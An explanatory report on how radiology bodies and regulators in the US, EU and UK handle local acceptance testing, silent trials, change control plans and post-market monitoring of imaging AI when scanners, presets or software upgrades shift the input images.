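In May 2026, American radiologists adopted their first general guidance on using AI, the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). It covers local acceptance testing, in which a practice evaluates a product on the practice's own data. The test images should vary in quality and come from different manufacturers, models and protocols. If the practice uses very-low-dose images or images that other AI software has already processed, the test should include those too. The practice should agree beforehand on its measures of acceptable performance and, for children, state the age groups it will test.

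These recommendations fit the evidence on acquisition shift well, but they leave the limits and the number of cases to each practice. They are voluntary, and the American College of Radiology says they do not set a legal standard of care. The college already recognises practices that follow a similar programme, ARCH-AI. AuntMinnie's *SIIM* reports that the college's council may approve formal accreditation in spring 2027.

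British guidance puts more weight on silent trials, also called shadow mode. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends them as a standard step, supplemented by tests on a local set enriched with positive and negative cases. These tests are meant to check that the software works with the hospital's patients, scanners and protocols, not to remeasure its general accuracy. One NHS evaluation of chest X-ray software, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026), followed this advice. Local governance teams were able to approve it as a service evaluation because the output couldn't affect care.

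European recommendations in *ESR Essentials* (2025) also call for local validation of products that already carry the CE mark, using data that reflect the hospital's protocols and patients. They rate the evidence for this as moderate. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (2026) adds that a hospital may need to adjust the threshold after this validation, where the law allows it.

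Silent trials still lack a common method. In 2022, Kwong and colleagues noted that reporting checklists covered algorithm development and clinical trials but covered little of the stage between them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that silent evaluations still varied in method and cited another review that had found no formal guidance for them. Several of the Toronto researchers have since joined an international collaboration on local evaluation, presented in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025).

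### Can a small hospital afford these tests?

One objection to testing a model before use is that few hospitals have the staff to do it. If two radiologists spend five minutes each on every one of 200 hand radiographs, the readings take 33 hours between them, not counting the time needed to extract the images and analyse the results. The Royal College of Radiologists accepts that formal evaluation depends on infrastructure, expertise and money that not every institution has.

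Hospitals can share much of the testing. The American College of Radiology allows regional groups or vendors to take on some of the roles. In radiotherapy, *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* (2025) suggests working with institutions that have similar equipment, and notes that a vendor can run the model on the hospital's images and return the results. Sharing works well for most of the test sequence if the hospitals use the same machines, software versions and presets. Shared testing wouldn't have found the file-format fault in Toronto, because that fault depended on how one hospital handled its images.

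Some proposals make it easier to check results after the model is in use. The American College of Radiology's *First practice parameter for imaging AI* (2026) describes Assess-AI, a registry that covers bone age, compares AI output with radiologists' reports and gives hospitals national figures for comparison. In Hall's *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring* (2026), Nina Kottler, who works for the AI company Mosaic Clinical Technologies, says private practices can use language models to make the same comparison and have a radiologist review a sample. Agreement with the report is weak evidence that the AI is right if the radiologist saw its answer first, which is likely with bone age. Radiologists don't see the AI's answer during a silent trial, so the method is more useful before the model goes live.

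A hospital can also keep the images and expert readings from its first test, so that experts don't have to read the same images again for later tests. Barati, Duan and colleagues, in *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model*, recommend that each institution maintain its own benchmark set and retest the model on it after every upgrade. The saved images can test a new version of the AI software, but testing a new X-ray machine requires new images.

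Even a very small test can catch a gross failure. The Toronto model wrongly flagged 31% of unobstructed kidneys in its original images. If it had been working normally, the probability that it would flag all ten unobstructed kidneys from ten different children would have been 0.31¹⁰, or less than one in 100,000. Running ten such cases through the hospital's own systems would have been enough to show that something was wrong. A radiologist interviewed for *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice* (2025) said that a radiology department in Sweden reviewed between a hundred and a thousand local cases before using its system. A small hospital that can't do this should at least test a few dozen of its own images from every machine and preset, and let a regional group with enough cases measure smaller drops in performance.

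## What do regulators require before and after approval?

In the United States, a manufacturer needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell software that reads medical images for diagnosis. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI-enabled devices (Yesil, 2026, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*). It asks manufacturers about scanners and imaging protocols, but mostly through recommendations. Its main guidance on AI sets no limit on how much accuracy a model may lose on unfamiliar equipment.

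### How imaging software reaches the US market

Most imaging AI enters the US market through a 510(k) application, in which the manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale (the predicate). Both must have the same intended use, and the new product must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) confirms that an AI program can be equivalent to a product without AI. New types of product with low or moderate risk take the De Novo route, and the riskiest products need full premarket approval.

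Equivalence is a relative standard. Suppose a company names an older bone-age program as its predicate and shows that its own program has the same MAD against expert readings. If both companies tested on clean images from similar machines, the comparison would not show how either program performs on images with a different tone curve. The value of a clearance therefore depends on which tests FDA asks for.

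For some types of product, FDA has turned such requests into binding rules called special controls. It did so in 2018 when it authorised Imagen's OsteoDetect, a program that marks wrist fractures on radiographs. These rules also apply to later products of the same type. Their test sets must contain enough cases from important subgroups, including groups defined by how the images were acquired, to measure performance in each. The labelling must list compatible imaging hardware and protocols and describe situations in which the software may fail, such as poor image quality.

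Manufacturers of this kind of fracture software are therefore legally required to examine how image acquisition affects it, although the rule sets no minimum number of machines. The rule covers software that detects and diagnoses disease, so it may not apply to a program that only estimates bone age.

### What FDA recommends on scanners, sites and unfamiliar images

The more general advice is in the draft guidance that FDA issued on 7 January 2025. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency listed finalising it among its top priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The final version will not bind manufacturers, who may propose another approach. But FDA can ask for missing information during a review, so companies have good reason to follow the guidance.

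In the draft, FDA warns that a model can learn to recognise the scanner instead of the disease, and that this shortcut is especially hard to find when the test images contain the same link between the two.

| Subject | Recommendation in the draft | Left to the manufacturer and FDA's reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible equipment | List the devices, or give a specification, with acceptable imaging protocols | How broad the specification may be |
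| Test sites | Use sites that supplied no development data, perhaps at least three in different parts of the US | How many makes of machine the sites should have |
| Separate results | Report performance by site and by imaging equipment | How many cases each machine should supply |
| Robustness | Assess reasonably foreseeable changes in the input, depending on the risk | Which changes to test, how strong, and how large a loss is acceptable |
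| Unsuitable images | Describe any quality checks on the input | Whether the product needs a check at all |
| Operating points | Explain how the threshold was chosen and report results at each available setting | Whether each scanner needs its own threshold |

The robustness recommendation comes closest to recommending a stress test, but it is only one sentence long. Its scope depends on which changes count as foreseeable. An upgrade to an X-ray machine's processing software surely counts, because manufacturers issue upgrades routinely. A hospital's switch from JPEG to PNG files, which disabled the kidney model in Toronto, is less obviously foreseeable. The draft mentions mismatched data types, but as something to monitor once the product is in use.

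Testing at several sites does not guarantee testing on different machines. Hospitals in Boston, Denver and Atlanta would satisfy the suggestion about geography even if all three used the same X-ray system with the same preset. Readers would see this if the manufacturer followed the recommendation to report results by equipment.

Results for separate subgroups can also be too imprecise to be useful. FDA asks only for "reasonable numbers" of patients in each subgroup, without a calculation of statistical power, unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subgroup. If a model finds nine of ten fractures imaged on one make of machine, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity on that make runs from 60% to 98%.

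Some of the draft's less prominent recommendations may matter more for bone age. It recommends that manufacturers process test images only as they would be processed in real use, and justify any exclusions by what the finished product does. Several bone-age studies removed poor-quality radiographs before measuring accuracy. Under this advice, a manufacturer could defend that choice if its software automatically rejected the same images, but not if it estimated an age for them.

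FDA also recommends measuring how much a device's output varies when the measurement is repeated, and accepts phantom or simulated data for this where suitable. In such a study, a manufacturer could process one raw exposure with several presets and report how much the estimated bone age changes. In the draft, FDA also asks for the disagreement between the experts who supplied the reference readings.

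The American College of Radiology's *ACR Comment Letter AI DSF Lifecycle* asks FDA to extend its coverage to AI-based image reconstruction, a source of acquisition shift that can affect image quality and diagnosis. For example, a CT scanner may use one company's network to reconstruct images and another company's network to detect disease in them. An update to the reconstruction network changes the input to the detection network, possibly without either company having tested the two together.

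### How much of the evidence can a hospital read?

The FDA's reviewers receive far more detail about a product's testing than hospitals do. The agency's 2018 announcement of its OsteoDetect decision describes two retrospective studies, one that tested the software alone on 1,000 radiographs and one in which 24 clinicians reviewed 200 cases. The announcement does not name the hospitals or X-ray machines or give results by machine. A hospital with unusual equipment would have to look for this information in the labelling or ask the manufacturer.

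*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) reviewed public documents for 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2015 to 2020. For 93 of them (72%), the documents reported no evaluation at more than one site. Some manufacturers may have tested at several sites without reporting it publicly. The review also predates the draft guidance, so it cannot show how well newer products have been tested.

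*FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that, of 1,357 authorised AI devices, only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated three for outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. We can infer little about robustness to new equipment from these low numbers. A careful trial at one hospital may have involved only one make of scanner, and a product without a registered trial may still have done well in a retrospective test on ten.

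The draft guidance could help. FDA recommends that labelling identify the study sites, report performance by imaging equipment with confidence intervals, and state known limitations. The guidance also offers a template for an optional model card, a short standard summary of a model's purpose, data and results. Until manufacturers routinely publish results for each machine, hospitals should ask for them before signing a contract, along with the software versions of the machines used in the test.

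### How a manufacturer can change an authorised model

A manufacturer that recalibrates or retrains its model may need a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which discourages small repairs. Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), FDA agrees to specified changes in advance, usually as part of the original application. The manufacturer can then make those changes without the delay of a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. FDA drafted guidance on these plans in April 2023, issued the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024, and revised it in August 2025.

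A plan has three parts. The hypothetical plan below shows what they might contain, using the Scottish breast-screening study, in which the AI needed a threshold of 0.27 before the mammography upgrade and 0.43 after it.

| Part | Possible content for a breast-screening model |
|---|---|
| Description of the changes | Reset the threshold to a value between 0.20 and 0.50 when a mammography machine receives new processing software |
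| Modification protocol | Collect examinations with known outcomes from the new version, choose the threshold on one half and test it on the other, and keep the change only if sensitivity and the recall rate stay within agreed limits |
| Impact assessment | Estimate the harm from a badly chosen threshold and explain how the tests and a return to the old setting would limit it |

Both thresholds from the Scottish study fall within the permitted range, so the manufacturer could have made the correction as soon as it had the data. A plan that used unlabelled images instead would need a safeguard against changes in the disease rate, because those changes can make such a correction harmful.

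Retraining fits the same structure. A bone-age company could plan to add radiographs from a new make of machine, retrain the network and test it on a fixed set that the developers never see. The protocol should also test images from the old machines, because a network that improves on the new images can get worse on the old ones.

A plan is useful only for changes that the manufacturer foresaw, and it does not detect problems. If nobody notices that the mammograms look different, nobody will reset the threshold, even though the plan permits it.

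In a research letter, Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that most manufacturers of AI devices do not use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) and called this a "missed opportunity" (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

The draft guidance also allows manufacturers to build several predefined operating points into their software. Manufacturers should specify who may select them and whether the choice applies to a patient, a site or a hospital network. A hospital could then change its threshold after an upgrade without changing the authorised software. It would still need local data to choose the right setting, and its staff would need to know which setting was active.

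### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, a new bone-age or fracture program needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. Software that informs a diagnosis is at least class IIa, the second of four risk levels, so it must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. The regulation requires software to perform reliably and repeatably for its intended use, and manufacturers to actively collect information about it after the sale. It doesn't specify how many scanners the software must be tested on or how much accuracy it may lose.

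The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties that concern robustness more directly. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device that a notified body must assess. Such a system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and maintain it throughout its life. It must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its surroundings, and its instructions must state its accuracy. Its development and test data must suit the setting where people will use it, which for a radiology model should include the imaging equipment.

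The two laws are meant to be applied through one procedure. The notified body that assesses the device also checks the AI requirements, and the manufacturer can put both sets of evidence in one file. As with the American change control plan, changes do not require a new assessment under the Act if the manufacturer specified them in advance and the first assessment covered them.

These high-risk duties, including the robustness duty, do not yet apply to medical devices. Under the Act as adopted, they apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed removing medical devices from the Act's direct scope and regulating their AI through the device rules.

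In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) still accepts many CE-marked devices under transitional arrangements, so much of the required evidence is the same as in the EU. Stricter rules on post-market surveillance took effect in June 2025 and require manufacturers to gather and assess data on their devices in use. The MHRA also runs AI Airlock, a programme in which it works through regulatory problems with the makers of selected products.

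The National Health Service (NHS) can be more demanding than the regulator. Yesil reports draft guidance that would limit five AI tools for prostate imaging to a two-year trial period instead of full adoption. A trial like this is a practical way to collect results from many scanners before a whole health service relies on a product.

### Who has to notice when a scanner update changes the results?

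A software upgrade on an X-ray machine involves at least three organisations. The machine's manufacturer knows what it changed but may not know which AI programs receive the images. The hospital knows the date of the upgrade, but the staff who arrange it may not be the ones who manage the AI. The AI company is best placed to judge how the upgrade affects its model, but may not be told that the upgrade happened.

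US law requires the AI company to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to FDA, and to have a quality system that deals with complaints and defects. The draft guidance also advises companies to actively look for shifts in input data. It notes that the systems that supply a model's input can change in ways "that may not be evident to users".

FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) product unless the special controls for that type of product include one. It can require monitoring as a special control in a De Novo decision or as a condition of full premarket approval. Because most imaging AI is cleared through the 510(k) process, active monitoring is largely voluntary in the United States.

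American hospitals are required to report only deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and reporting malfunctions is voluntary. If an upgrade added six months to every bone-age estimate, some children would have extra blood tests or start treatment at the wrong time. Few of these cases would look like a serious injury from a device, and a doctor seeing one child at a time would struggle to notice the pattern. Incident reports are therefore a poor way to find this kind of error.

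The EU's AI Act would give the hospital a more explicit role. The hospital must monitor a high-risk system according to the manufacturer's instructions and inform the manufacturer of risks. Where it controls the input data, it must also ensure the data suit the system's purpose. A radiology department that chooses its own processing presets has some control over the input.

A contract can close part of the gap sooner by requiring the hospital to tell the AI company about equipment upgrades and the company to check a sample of images after each one. DICOM files also have a field for the machine's software version. A program that reads this field could warn staff when a new version first appears, without a statistical test or a wait for hundreds of images. It would miss a changed preset if the version number stayed the same.

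Someone also needs the authority to act on a warning. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker, who heads the patient-safety organisation ECRI, advised hospitals at a November 2026 conference to decide before installing a device who can take it offline. He also doubted that a clinician's brief look at an X-ray gives much protection unless the hospital measures how often such checks catch serious errors. His doubt applies strongly to bone-age estimation, where a glance can reveal a foot or an upside-down hand but not an estimate that is eight months too high.

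### The new American surveillance project

The FDA has begun to fill the gap in monitoring by paying ECRI to monitor the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on 3 December 2026. Schabacker had first described it on 18 November, without giving its value or timetable or naming any participating hospitals.

ECRI plans to form an advisory group of US hospitals and analyse 12 months of data from devices in use. Yesil reports that recruitment runs until March 2027 and that the results will appear in public dashboards and evaluation reports. According to a Taiwanese news summary, *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026), ECRI will also test selected devices in its own laboratory.

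Pooling data would shorten the wait for enough bone-age images, since ten hospitals as busy as the one in Leipzig could collect 500 in about a month. But a test on the pooled images could still miss the effect of an upgrade at only one hospital. To detect it, ECRI would need to record the machine, software version and preset for each examination, and compare results before and after each change. It is not yet public whether ECRI will collect these details.

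The laboratory tests could be even more informative about acquisition shift, because an independent laboratory can run the same stress test on several products and publish the results side by side. Hospitals have rarely had this kind of comparison, since manufacturers usually choose their own test images.

The contract does not require any hospital to take part or any manufacturer to fix the problems ECRI finds. ECRI also runs a voluntary reporting network, which it has expanded to cover errors and near misses involving AI. These reports can reveal unexpected faults, but they cannot be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many errors went unreported.

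On 1 December 2026 the American College of Radiology, a professional body, launched an accreditation programme for facilities that use AI, starting with ten pilot sites in early 2027 (*ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). Assessors will look at local acceptance testing and continuous monitoring, and each facility will have to keep an inventory of its AI products. Without an inventory, a hospital cannot work out which models an X-ray upgrade will affect.

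Two federal research programmes may produce better monitoring tools. FDA scientists are developing methods to detect changes in a device's inputs and trace the causes of poor performance (FDA, *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring*). PRECISE-AI funds tools that monitor and maintain AI devices. Its backers list changes in data acquisition among the reasons a model may get worse (Healthcare IT News, *HHS to fund AI-enabled medical device maintenance tools*).

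### Should regulators make stress tests compulsory?

No regulator described here requires a standard stress test for every imaging model. Such a test could catch weaknesses like those of the 16Bit bone-age model, which appeared only on altered images. It also makes more sense for the manufacturer to run the test once than for hundreds of hospitals to repeat it.

Testing a model on altered images takes little computing time. The Maryland researchers applied 33 alterations to the 1,202 images of the Digital Hand Atlas. At 1.1 seconds per image, the speed of the free 16Bit application, all 39,666 estimates would take about 12 hours on one computer. Most of the effort goes into choosing realistic alterations, documenting the test and dealing with the results.

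Those costs fall hardest on small companies. The law firm ArentFox Schiff argues in *Beyond the Algorithm* that rules covering a product's whole life raise barriers to entry and concentrate the market among fewer companies. A delay can also hurt patients if it keeps a useful fracture detector out of emergency departments that have no radiologist at night. One more computer test would add little to this burden, but requiring companies to X-ray phantoms on every make of machine could add a lot.

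Industry groups and hospitals want any new duties to depend on risk. In November 2024, FDA discussed with its advisers how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, and it later asked for public comments on the question. The Health Innovation Alliance favoured compulsory studies after sale for high-risk devices and lighter oversight for the rest, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other organisations, used its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) to ask FDA to focus oversight on higher-risk devices and address hospitals' lack of infrastructure and resources, as the trade magazine 24x7 reports.

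It makes sense to regulate riskier software more strictly, but risk classes depend mostly on how much harm an error could do and less on how likely anyone is to notice it. Bone-age software might count as fairly low-risk because a doctor also considers the child's height, growth and hormone levels, but its errors are hard to see. A sensible scheme would require more evidence where users can't easily check the output, even if a single error does only moderate harm.

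The best-supported objection to a fixed official test is that it could give false assurance. The Mayo Clinic's bone-age model did well on the kinds of alteration it had trained on, and every manufacturer would have an incentive to train for a fixed test. A hospital that saw an official pass might then skip its own silent trial.

Regulators could discourage manufacturers from tailoring models to the test by keeping some of the image alterations secret and changing them each year. They could also require manufacturers to publish the results without setting a universal pass mark. Hospitals could then compare products under conditions similar to their own, and the FDA could still refuse a model with an alarming weakness. A compulsory pass mark is harder to justify at present because researchers have not yet shown how closely drops in performance on altered images match those on images from new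 equipment.
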